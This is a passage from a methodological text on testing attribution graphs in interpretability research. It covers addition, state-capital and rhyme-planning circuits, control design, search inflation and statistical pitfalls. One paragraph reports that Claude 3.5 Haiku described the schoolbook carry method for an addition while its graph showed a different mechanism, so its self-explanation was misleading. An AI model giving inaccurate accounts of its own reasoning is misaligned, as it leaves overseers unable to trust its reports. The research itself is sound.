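In the graph, one path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature called "_6 + _9", which promotes "the sum ends in 5". Another path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to "the sum is near 92". A further path has intermediate precision. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the estimate and the last digit together determine the answer.

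"_6 + _9" is a lookup-table feature, meaning that it responds to a particular combination of inputs, like an entry in a memorized addition table. The team first mistook it for a detector of sums ending in 5. The operand plot easily separates the two labels. A detector of sums ending in 5 would be active on 1,000 of the 10,000 sums, while a "_6 + _9" feature would be active only on the 200 that combine a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9.

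Because of the parallelogram constraint introduced earlier, the model would need lookup-table features as an intermediate step that combines the two numbers before any feature can detect the last digit of their sum.

The constraint also applies to "_6 + _9", which responds to the two digits in either order, according to Lindsey and colleagues. If it fires on 6 + 9 and on 9 + 6, and gets only direct inputs from the two numbers, it must also fire on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. If its plot is blank for both of these, something else must contribute, such as another combining step or a difference in attention between the prompts.

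Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by setting each supernode to the negative of its original value:

| Suppressed group | Result |
|---|---|
| "_6" | The last-digit path falls and "the sum is near 92" stays mostly intact. The model answers 98 |
| "_9" | The last-digit path falls in the same way. The model answers 91 |
| Numbers near 30 or near 59 | The size path falls and the last-digit path stays intact |
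| "_6 + _9" | The model's answers spread over a range of 5 |
| "The sum ends in 95" | The answers spread over a wider range |

The separation between the paths is good evidence for the graph. Damaging the last-digit path changed the last digit but left the tens digit at 9, as we would expect if another path supplies the size of the answer.

The exact answers are harder to interpret. With "_6" suppressed, the model gave 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "_9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise treating such "numerology" skeptically.

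They are right to be cautious, because nothing in the graph implies that the remaining digit would count twice, and the explanation came after the result. If the last digit were random, an explanation of this kind would match at least one of two answers about 19% of the time. The prediction from the graph, that the last digit would change and the tens digit would not, was correct, but it didn't specify the new last digit.

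The substitution in the *Polymer* citation, described earlier, was a better test of the digit because the graph implied the new year in advance. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed "_6 + _9" on that prompt without replacing it. This had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction through later features for the sum. That indirect effect could easily have failed to appear, so it supports the graph, in which the lookup is an intermediate step.

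When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added the numbers, it described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. But the graph for its answer contained the same lookup and size features as before, so the explanation was misleading.

The evidence from this sum therefore solidly supports two largely separate paths, one for the last digit and one for the size. It also supports the lookup-table features, although other research describes addition in terms of a helix that the graphs don't show.

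### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A model could complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two ways. It could identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could go directly from Dallas to Austin because the two names often occur together. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains both routes. Features for "Dallas" promote "Texas", which promotes "say Austin", and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" skips "Texas". A separate path runs from the word "capital" to "say a capital" and then to "say Austin".

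Lindsey and colleagues first suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" while "Texas" stayed about the same. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital.

When the model lost the city, it still gave an answer of the right type in place of "Austin", but when it lost the request for a capital, the type of answer changed. These errors match the two separate paths in the graph. They are informative because a damaged model could have produced almost any word.

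*ADAG* lists the output probabilities after interventions on automatically formed groups of features, using a version of the Dallas question. For many groups, the probability of "Austin" stayed above 99%. For a group labelled "Austin Dallas capital", it fell to 2.6%, but the most likely output became "0", at 66%, and the beginning of "Sacramento" reached only 11.5%. This shows that the group matters to the answer, but it is much weaker evidence about the group's role than a switch to another capital would be.

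Substituting "California" features for "Texas" features tested a prediction made in advance, that the model would answer "Sacramento", and it did. To find the California features, Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They repeated the swap with features for other places. When the new place wasn't a US state, the injection had to be stronger, possibly because such features fit less naturally into a circuit for state capitals.

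The result also holds outside Claude. Gemma-2-2B made the same switch in the experiment described earlier, and Birardi and Paulo's swaps between all 50 states succeeded for most pairs.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model, using the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. The resulting circuit again has groups of neurons for "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Because the neurons are part of the model itself, the Texas step in this circuit can't be an artifact of a transcoder.

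However, the neurons' labels are less precise than the group names. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas. One neuron in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'". The researchers also excluded 12 neurons by hand. The study supports a Texas step in a third model family, after Claude and Gemma, though making the step visible took some human judgement.

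The swap shows that the features for a state can determine the answer when a researcher changes them strongly, but none of these results show how much the normal answer depends on the Texas step. On an ordinary run, much of the support for the answer may come from the shortcut. In their joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in Gemma-2-2B too.

A further experiment could divide the effect between the routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppressing "Dallas" lowers the logit for "Austin" by 3.0, but by only 1.0 when the researcher also holds the "Texas" features at their original values. That 1.0 must come from the shortcut or some other route around "Texas", and the remaining 2.0 depends on the "Texas" features. If attention is free to change, part of the 1.0 could also come from heads that attend to different words.

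The two-step route passes every test researchers have tried on it. But the summary "the model works out the state first" is too strong, because it leaves out the shortcut.

### Planning a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", and the second is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues drew the graph for "rabbit", they expected to find that the model had improvised, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line, as a model that writes one word at a time could do.

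In the graph, features for the sound of "it" already activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", on the line break before the second line. These features then promote "say rabbit" just before the final word. Suppressing both candidates and injecting "green" changed the final word only when the researchers intervened at the line break.

To find out whether the plan also affects the words in between, Lindsey and colleagues drew another graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. In it, the same "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" should therefore change the middle of the line as well as the end. It did, and the new wording suited "habit".

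To see how often this works, the team took a random sample of 25 poems, injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position, and let the model write the line. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. Injecting a random feature would hardly ever make a line end in exactly "green", so this is a strong result even though the sample isn't very large. If the team tried both words on every poem, there were 50 cases, and the margin of error is about ±13 percentage points.

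The new lines often lead up naturally to the injected word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This line no longer rhymes with the first, so the injected word must have overridden the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues also present the "rabbit" injection as a success, although it produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which ends in a word with a similar meaning instead of "rabbit" itself. It is therefore unclear how strictly they counted successes.

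Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. Either the transcoder lacks features for some planned words or the model doesn't always plan, and the graphs can't show which. The experiments are good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme and sometimes does, but they don't establish how often.

### The same question in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested rhyme planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They applied the two conditions introduced earlier. A representation of the planned word or concept must cause the model both to produce it later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning).

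One of Hanna and Ameisen's experiments supports their objection to relying on decodable words alone. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. A probe could often predict the animal from the activations on the last token of the prompt, especially in Llama-3 8B and Qwen-3 8B. They then replaced that token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt that led to a different animal. The models switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

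*Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It calls a position "planning-compatible" if a probe can decode the rhyme there much better than elsewhere. The stricter label, "causally active planning site", applies only if replacing the position's hidden state with one from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output to that rhyme.

For the rhyme experiments, Hanna and Ameisen had a larger Qwen model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, and let each of the five models complete them. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. The team then drew graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model. In the larger models, the graphs suggest a different process from the one in Haiku:

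1. At the end of the first line, features for its final sound become active, along with features that mark the end of a line.
2. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan.
3. Near the end of the second line, "near end of line" features make attention heads look back to the end of the first line.
4. The heads bring the rhyme features forward, and these promote a rhyming word.

If this account is right, suppressing the "end of line" features on the first line should stop the model from rhyming, because the heads would no longer attend to the right position. Suppressing the "near end of line" features on the second line should also stop it. Setting either group of features to −5 times its original activation cut rhyming accuracy from 100% to below 20% in all models except the smallest. The lines remained fluent, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop.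 Multiplying the "near end of line" features by five early in the line made all models except the smallest rhyme more than two tokens sooner than normal.

The third step depends on attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed, so Hanna and Ameisen tested it separately. They found the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they suppressed "near end of line". They then redirected only that attention to the start token. Rhyming accuracy dropped well below 100%, but stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than with the feature interventions. These heads therefore account for only part of the effect.

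Hanna and Ameisen tested forward planning by multiplying the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and injecting those of another couplet at seven times their original activation. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen compare this with the 14B model's normal accuracy of 60%, which may make the intervention look more effective than it was, because they intervened only on couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly. Still, producing a specific new rhyme this often is clear evidence of forward planning.

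If steering makes the model plan backward from a new rhyme, the words it writes before the rhyme should make that rhyme easier to reach. To test this, the team removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, then had the model complete each while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line.

Steering did change the words in between, and in the larger models it changed them more than random sampling did. But the new words apparently didn't help the model reach the new rhyme. The steering stayed on while the model produced the last word, which may be a weakness of the test. If the steering was strong enough to determine the rhyme by itself, it could have hidden a small benefit from the new wording.

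The test without steering is also ambiguous. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time from the steered lines, compared with nearly 100% from the original lines. The gap could mean that the original wording helped set up the original rhyme. But the sample contained only lines that had led to a successful rhyme, which guarantees a high score for the original wording. The evidence supports Hanna and Ameisen's cautious conclusion that these couplets show no strong backward planning.

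They did find signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, a feature such as "say night" was active before the phrase "in the night". When they activated such features midway through simple stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase leading up to the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of attempts produced coherent text that contained the word and adapted its wording to fit.

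The models' planning also varies across grammatical tasks. Planning features help the model choose "an" before "accountant", and they also help it choose "is" when the answer is 1. Intervening on the same number of random features had little effect on either task. In Spanish, intervening on the features for a planned noun hardly affected the choice between "el" and "la", mainly because few such features were active. A model may therefore plan in one construction but not in another that looks very similar.

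*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models from 1 to 32 billion parameters. It describes the circuits as similar to those in Haiku. Its definition of planning also requires that the words in between make the planned word more likely, so the disagreement probably has more to do with how each study measures the effect of those words than with what "planning" means. The verdict for Qwen-3 is that the rhyme features control which rhyme comes later, but nobody has yet used these graphs to show convincingly that the features shape the line leading up to it.

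## Deciding whether a prediction has passed

In the Michael Jordan experiment, a 10% drop in the features on the other path would count as staying mostly intact, but a 40% drop might too. Before running the experiment, the researcher has to choose a measure of the effect, a comparison that shows what to expect if the graph is wrong, and a threshold that separates a pass from a fail, so that the verdict doesn't depend on who reads the results.

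Whether a prediction passes can depend on the measure used. When Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect Gemma-2-2B from Utah's capital to Iowa's, the logit for Des Moines rose 14.0 above that of the best competing capital, yet the model produced rambling text about Utah that never named Des Moines. In another test, they tried to replace "Georges", the first name of the painter of *La Grande Jatte*, with "Claude", the first name of the painter of *Water Lilies*. Their text-matching rule counted this as a success, although the probability of "Claude" peaked at about 0.06 and "Georges" remained more likely. The test would have failed Jacopin's standard for a behavioural effect, which requires a probability of at least 0.1.

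A measure can also work on one set of prompts and fail on another. For a while, Birardi and Paulo relied on whether the new answer's logit ever rose above its normal level. Among state-capital swaps that at first lowered the logits of both answers, the new answer's logit later rose above that level in 92% of cases with labelled features and 29% with random ones. On similar swaps between books, the figures were 92% and 89%. The rate for random features was probably so high because there were so few possible answers that almost any disturbance could raise the right one. Birardi and Paulo stopped using this as a main measure.

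### Checks that never reach the model

The weakest check compares a statement with the graph itself. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that explains attribution graphs in ordinary language. A language model writes the explanation, then lists the factual claims it contains. The software checks these claims against the graph's connections and stored activations. The same language model judges whether vaguer claims, such as those about what the early layers do, fit the data.

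Of 308 claims about circuits, 297 (96%) passed. This shows that the explanations describe the graphs accurately, but not that the graphs are correct, because an accurate description of a wrong graph would score just as well.

In separate experiments on the model, Eidt and Feldhus also found that ablating the traced features and paths changed the output probability more than ablating random ones. They measured the absolute size of the change, so the result supports the claim that these features matter but doesn't test whether the written explanations correctly describe what the features do.

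### From direction to size on new prompts

Predictions about the underlying model can meet increasingly difficult standards. The examples below use the chain from "accountant" to "an", where the graph predicts that removing A will lower the logit for "an" by 0.6. The tolerances are invented.

| Standard | Example of a pass | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The logit falls | The effect may be tiny, or any damage might cause it |
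| Ranking | Removing A has a larger effect than removing features with less influence | All the effects may be ten times too small |
| Size | The logit falls by 0.4 to 0.8 | The agreement may be limited to this prompt |
| Size on unseen prompts | On at least 24 of 30 new prompts, the fall is within a third of the value predicted by that prompt's own graph | The route may still differ from the one in the graph |

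The chance of correctly predicting the direction of a change by luck is often much higher than one half. Suppose that removing random features lowers the correct answer's logit in 80% of cases. A researcher who made ten independent predictions of a fall would then get at least nine right about 38% of the time, even if the graph were useless. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, this would happen only about 1% of the time. The researcher therefore needs to know how often removing random features produces the predicted change.

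Predicting a specific new answer, such as Sacramento, sets a harder test to pass than predicting only the direction of a change, but it still doesn't test the size of any edge. Ameisen and colleagues describe their perturbation results as "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations. This mainly concerns direction and rough importance.

The last standard needs the most preparation, because each new prompt needs its own graph and written prediction. Applying the original graph's numbers to new prompts would instead test whether the mechanism and its strength stay the same across prompts.

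### What the ranking tests leave out

Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between influence and ablation effects, which meets the ranking standard reasonably well. Influence is therefore useful for deciding which of several hundred features to test first.

However, a high rank correlation is compatible with large errors of two other kinds. Take four features and some invented effects on a logit:

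| Feature removed | Predicted change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| P | −0.60 | −0.06 |
| Q | −0.40 | +0.04 |
| R | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| S | −0.10 | −0.01 |

If we ignore the signs, both columns rank the features in the order P, Q, R, S, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But two of the four predictions have the wrong sign, and every predicted change is ten times too big. The correlation of 0.72, which also ignores signs, would not have revealed either problem.

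Researchers can test the predicted direction of effects by comparing the share that have the predicted sign with the same share for random features. They can test the predicted size using the ratio of measured to predicted change, which should be close to 1. Both measures require predictions from the signed edges, and researchers should report them separately for direct and indirect effects.

A test on a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in several steps, gave a similar correlation. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built attribution graphs for the diffusion model FLUX.1[schnell]. Each graph explains the preactivation of one feature instead of an output token. For 30 combinations of feature, prompt and step, they compared the graphs with pairwise ablation, which measures how removing one feature in the original model changes another.

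The Spearman correlation was 0.658 with 500 backward passes per graph and 0.691 with 1,500. The larger graphs kept about twice as many nodes after pruning (652 instead of 317), which made them considerably harder to read for a small gain in accuracy. These values aren't directly comparable with 0.72 because the models and procedures differ. They suggest that the ranking isn't unique to language models, but a rank correlation can't show whether the predicted sizes are right.

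### Controls that match the intervention

In one of the larger tests of this kind, Birardi and Paulo evaluated probe prompting, which labels features by their activation signatures. They ran 44,596 swaps on Gemma-2-2B in four subject areas: state capitals, book authors, company founders and painters' first names. Each prompt requires two steps, such as going from a fictional character to a book and then to its author. The labelled features therefore fall into three fields: the input (the character), the intermediate step (the book) and the answer (the author).

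By default, they suppressed the features for the original subject and added 20 times the normal contribution of the features for the new one. They left attention free to change. They then compared the labelled features with two kinds of control:

- **Random features.** For each swap, they drew three random sets with the same number of features in each layer, using only features outside the labelled groups. If these sets work as well, the labels don't matter.
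- **Influence-matched features.** They ranked the features in each graph by influence and took them from the top until their total influence matched that of the labelled features. If these work as well, any important features would do.

The influence-matched sets contain fewer features than the labelled sets, and the random sets may not match the labelled sets' influence. Using both controls makes it harder to explain a success by the number of features, their layers or their influence alone.

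The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the intended new answer. "Best strength" means the researchers searched for a strength that worked when the default failed. "Best fields" means that, for each swap, they also picked the most successful of the seven possible combinations of fields.

| Subject area | Labelled, all fields, default strength | Labelled, all fields, best strength | Labelled, best fields and strength | Random, best strength | Influence-matched, best strength |
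|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 31.4 | 43.1 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Books | 6.7 | 15.6 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Products | 23.5 | 25.8 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Paintings | 4.4 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

For paintings, the influence-matched figure covers only 56 of the 90 swaps, and the labelled features succeeded in 16.1% of those 56. Eight swaps worked only with the labelled features and three only with the control, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The influence-matched figure for products also seems to cover fewer swaps than the others, since the reported counts add up only if there were 90 swaps instead of 132.

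The figures for random features in the state swaps also contain an error. One table in the paper gives their success rate as 4.6% before the search for a better strength and 0.7% after it. The rate can't fall under the same scoring rule, because extra attempts can't undo a success. Another table gives the rate before the search as 0.2%. The labelled features did far better than the random ones whichever figure is used.

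A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the labels. Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect the model's answers for 49 other states to Austin, using 22 features that a person had selected and grouped. This worked for 38 states, but for none when they shuffled the features' labels. Both conditions used the same features, so the correct grouping must have contributed to the successes.

Random features are still a fairly weak control, and a stricter one uses features chosen by another sensible method. Mazur and colleagues used this stricter control when they tried to make FLUX.1[schnell] draw objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign. In every condition they suppressed a "red" feature and three others, varying only how they chose the three. An annotator judged the images without knowing the condition.

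With features from the attribution graph, 82.1% of images had the requested colour, compared with 76.7% for features that tend to be active at the same time as "red". The difference was not statistically significant, and choosing the second set requires no graph. Features from the graph destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the second set. If the graph's features had been compared only with random features, the graph could have looked essential for changing the colour.

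### How a search inflates success

The state-capital figures rise from 31.4% to 72.8% with the same labels. Using only the state and capital fields for every swap gives 43.6% at the default strength. Picking the best combination for each swap gives 69.8%, and searching for a better strength adds the remaining three points.

Searching raises the success rate even for a method that doesn't work. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of succeeding by accident, the chance of at least one success in seven attempts is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. A control given one attempt would succeed 5% of the time, and the difference would look like evidence for the labels.

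In this study, the controls received the same search over strengths but not the search over combinations of fields. The second search made a large difference in an earlier version of the Austin experiment, where the software could also choose among field combinations for the influence-ranked features. With that search, the top 21, 100 and 200 features succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of states. When Birardi and Paulo treated each set as a single unit, the figures fell to 6%, 12% and 2%. Their own labelled features, with the search over combinations, succeeded for 82%.

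They regard the lower figures as the fair ones because the earlier version used their labels to divide the influence-ranked features into fields, so it couldn't show what happens without the labels. But the later version runs a search on the labelled features and not on the control, so it isn't fully fair either. A better control would divide the influence-ranked features into three groups at random and then try all seven combinations.

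The existing data allow a more even comparison, using all three fields and searching only over strengths. Under these conditions, the labelled features redirected 43.1% of the state swaps, the influence-matched features 4.2%, and the random ones 0.7%. The labels clearly help with state capitals, but 43.1% is a better estimate of their advantage than 72.8%. For books, the labelled features' rate falls from the headline 77.8% to 15.6%.

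The same problem affects the layer ranges in constrained patching. If the labelled features get their best range, each control needs its own best range too. Choosing the settings on separate prompts avoids this. Birardi and Paulo noticed that the best combination of fields depended largely on the target state, so one could choose the combination for Texas using half of the other states, then report the success rate on the other half.

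### Preservation, localization and minimality

The tests so far concern single features or groups of features. A claim about a whole circuit is stronger, because it implies that the components in the diagram perform the task and the rest of the model doesn't. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns this claim into statistical tests. Its circuits consist of attention heads and MLPs instead of transcoder features, but the same reasoning applies.

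*Preservation* means that the circuit alone should perform the task as well as the full model. The researchers run the circuit with everything else ablated and let Δ be its score minus the model's score on one example. The circuit passes if the data are consistent with

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε

With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the circuit should beat the model on between 40% and 60% of examples. The size of each win or loss doesn't matter, so a circuit that wins narrowly on half the examples and loses badly on the other half would pass.

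*Localization* means the model shouldn't be able to do the task without the circuit. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the model's scores with the circuit removed should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. If the two sets of scores are dependent, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit.

*Minimality* means that the circuit has no unnecessary edges. To measure the effect of removing an unnecessary edge, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the added edges. If removing an original edge has no larger effect, that edge is probably unnecessary.

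The tests covered six circuits from earlier research. Two were hard-coded into small models, so their true structure was known. Of the other four, the induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, the docstring circuit predicts variable names in Python documentation, one circuit identifies indirect objects, and another chooses a later year.

| Circuit | Preservation | Localization | Minimality |
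|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The hard-coded circuits show that a correct circuit can pass. But a pass means only that the test found no clear departure from the ideal, which is more likely when the dataset is small. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their preservation and localization tests miss a real departure.

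Despite their failures, the indirect-object and later-year circuits do capture something specific to their tasks. The researchers also tested whether each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits would. With a sample of 100 random circuits and a significance level of 5%, a circuit must beat at least 96 to pass. These two passed even when the random circuits were 90% of the model's size. Both contain some unnecessary edges, however. About half of the edges in the later-year circuit could be removed without making it less faithful.

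To apply the preservation test to an attribution graph, a researcher would keep the features in the pruned graph active and remove all the others. The researcher would also have to remove the error nodes, because they would otherwise contribute to the match.

### The value that replaces a removed activation

Removing a component means replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value can change the result. Shi and colleagues compared using zero with using the component's activation on a similar prompt in which a key word is changed. For "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", they might use activations from the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, so that almost any year could complete it.

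When researchers knocked out components by replacing their activations with those from the changed prompt, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out only the circuit, on both the indirect-object and later-year tasks. This makes little sense if the damage measures how much a component matters. The result disappeared when they used zeros as the replacements. They suspect an artifact of the dataset and conclude that knockout effects alone aren't enough to judge a circuit.

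A transcoder feature's activation can be set to zero or replaced with its activation on another prompt, and these interventions test different things. For the "say a capital" feature in the prompt about Dallas, setting the activation to zero tests whether the answer depends on the feature at all. Replacing it with the activation from the Oakland prompt tests whether the answer depends on how the feature's activation differs between the two prompts. If the feature is equally active in both, the replacement will have no effect, even though the feature may be essential for naming a capital. The written prediction should therefore specify the replacement value, and a result that appears with only one of the two interventions needs an explanation.

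### Necessity when paths run in parallel

A feature is necessary for an answer if the model can't produce the answer without it, and sufficient if activating it is enough to produce the answer. Many accurate graphs fail a simple necessity test because they contain parallel paths, like the two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Removing the paths separately and together gives more information. Here are three patterns with invented changes in the answer's logit:

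| How the two groups work | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute independently | −2.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| Each makes up for most of the other's loss | −0.5 | −0.5 | −4.0 |
| They are consecutive steps on one path | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

If the answer normally leads the runner-up by 3.0, the model in the first two cases keeps its answer when either group is removed alone and changes it only when both are removed. A researcher who removed each group separately and looked only at the answer would conclude that neither matters. Measuring the logit shows the contribution in the first case, but in the second, only removing both groups together shows how much they matter.

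The experiments on FLUX.1[schnell] contain a real example. The graph for a "cat" feature includes a feature that is active on the word "dog" and suppresses "cat". On prompts that asked for a dog, Mazur and colleagues removed the dog from 29 of 36 images by suppressing the "dog" features, but a cat appeared in only one. Reversing the suppressor alone never produced a cat. Doing both produced a cat in 13 of 36 images. They used different strengths for the joint intervention, so the comparison isn't exact, but neither intervention alone would have revealed the combined effect.

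Whether features are sufficient to produce an output also depends on what else is active in the model. Injecting "California" features is enough to produce "Sacramento" in a prompt that asks for a capital, because the "say a capital" features are already active. The same injection probably wouldn't produce "Sacramento" in a prompt about the weather. It shows only that the features can specify the state when the rest of the circuit is active.

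### Many tests and fewer independent ones

If a graph has 20 edges and each edge's test has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one will pass by luck is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 edges, each edge would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less.

The number of tests determines how many random control sets the researcher needs. If a feature's effect is larger than that of all 100 random sets, the smallest p-value the comparison can give is 1/101, or about 0.01. Reaching 0.0025 takes at least 399 random sets. Unreported tests count toward the total too, including those on discarded layers, strengths, positions and measures.

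Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't always make a test stricter for the graph. In the minimality test of Shi and colleagues, a significant result means that an edge is unnecessary. Correcting for the many edges tested makes such results rarer, so the circuit passes more easily.

Large samples can also contain less information than they seem to. The 2,450 state swaps come from only 50 states, and some targets, such as Nevada and Alaska, almost never worked, whatever the original state. The swaps are therefore not independent trials, and p-values calculated as if they were are too small. It would be better to calculate a success rate for each target state and look at how much the 50 rates vary.

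The colour experiment has the same problem. Mazur and colleagues generated 240 images for each condition, from eight prompts with 30 random starting points each. With the features chosen from the graph, the object was unrecognizable in 33 images (13.8%), and 30 of those came from a single prompt, for a blue strawberry on a white plate. A new set of eight prompts could therefore produce a very different rate.

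### A checklist for published validations

The questions below apply to any published test of an attribution graph or its labels. The second column lists the answers for the state-capital swaps by Birardi and Paulo.

| Question | State-capital swaps |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers intervene on the underlying model? | Yes, with attention free to change |
| Did they predict something that general damage wouldn't produce? | Yes, a specific new capital |
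| Did they fix the measure in advance? | No. They loosened the text-matching rule after reading outputs that a stricter rule had rejected, but applied it to every condition |
| Did they fix the features, layers and strength in advance? | Only for the default test, which gives 31.4% |
| Do the controls match the number, layers and influence of the features? | Each control matches some of these |
| Did the controls get the same search? | For strength, but not for combinations of fields |
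| Which standard does the result meet? | A named answer, without a predicted size |
| Did they test new prompts without changing the method? | Yes, in three other subject areas, with best-case rates from 18.9% to 77.8% |
| How many independent cases are there? | At most about 50 states, not 2,450 pairs |
| Did they report failures? | Yes, including the weak results for paintings and examples of several kinds of failure |
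| Which part of the graph did they test? | The labels and groups. The swaps don't test individual edges |

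## When a prediction fails, or the graph cannot make one

A failed prediction doesn't always refute the graph. The intervention may have been unable to produce the effect, or the step that decides the answer may be missing from the graph. A researcher can look for the cause in this order, which starts with the cheap checks:

1. Confirm that the intervention could have produced the effect at the chosen strength and layer range.
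2. Repeat it with attention patterns free to change.
3. Check how much of the target's input comes from error nodes.
4. List the features that became active only after the intervention.
5. Find out whether other components made up for the change.
6. Test the labels on new inputs.

### Could the experiment have shown the effect?

A prediction can fail because the intervention was too weak, or because its layer range held fixed the MLP that was supposed to respond. The researcher can distinguish these problems from a wrong hypothesis by repeating the intervention at several strengths. In the A-B-C chain, with A in layer 10, B in layer 20 and C in layer 30, the researcher could try steering factors of 0.5, 0 and −1.

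- If the range covers layer 20, C won't respond through B at any strength.
- If the intervention is too weak, C falls a little and then falls further as the strength increases.
- If layer 20 is free and C stays where it was even after B has dropped to zero, neither the strength nor the range is to blame.

A positive control (a test with a known result) checks the rest of the setup. B's fall from 4.0 to 1.0 should remove 3.0 times its decoder vector from the output of layer 20. The researcher can subtract that amount directly, with attention and normalization frozen and layers 21 to 29 held at their normal outputs. The change then reaches C only through fixed linear weights, so C has to fall by 1.5. If it doesn't, the code has a bug and the original failure is not evidence about the graph.

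### The answer depends on where the model attends

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, "Sally" features at the first mention of the name have direct edges to "say Sally" features and to the output. A researcher could predict from this that suppressing the "Sally" features will weaken the answer, and would probably be right. But the graph doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting".

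Small transformers solve this kind of problem with induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The key step is matching the two occurrences of "Aunt", which determines an attention pattern. The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the first sentence had "Cousin Sally" instead.

The graph for the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II has the same gap. It traces the answer "B" back to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

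One warning sign is a graph whose main edges run directly from an earlier copy of the answer to the last token. Running the intervention once with attention patterns frozen and once with them free can show whether attention caused the failure.

### Attributions to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to cover the missing step. A head decides where to attend by computing a score for each pair of positions. The position that attends is the query and the position it attends to is the key. With x_q and x_k for their residual streams, and leaving out a constant scale,

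score = x_q · W_QK x_k

where W_QK is a fixed matrix for each head. Sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream split each vector into features, so that x_q = Σ a_i v_i and x_k = Σ a_j v_j, plus a bias and an error on each side. Multiplying out gives

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_i · W_QK v_j) + bias and error terms

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Kamath and colleagues call the terms QK attributions and sort them by size to find which pairs made the head attend.

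The attention pattern also depends on the scores of the other positions, because they all pass through a softmax together. Suppose there are only two positions, with scores of 5 and 2. The first gets about 95% of the attention. If one pair of features contributes 3 of its 5 points, removing that pair leaves each position with 50%. If the other position had scored −4 instead, the first would have kept nearly all of the attention. A large QK attribution is therefore not enough to predict a large change in the pattern.

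The researcher also has to know which heads matter for a given edge. Between transcoder features several layers apart, the number of possible routes grows exponentially. With 12 heads per layer and ten layers, there are 13^10 routes, or about 138 billion, even before counting the different positions at which a route could stop. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by drawing edges only between autoencoder features in adjacent layers. For a source feature s and a target feature t, head h then contributes

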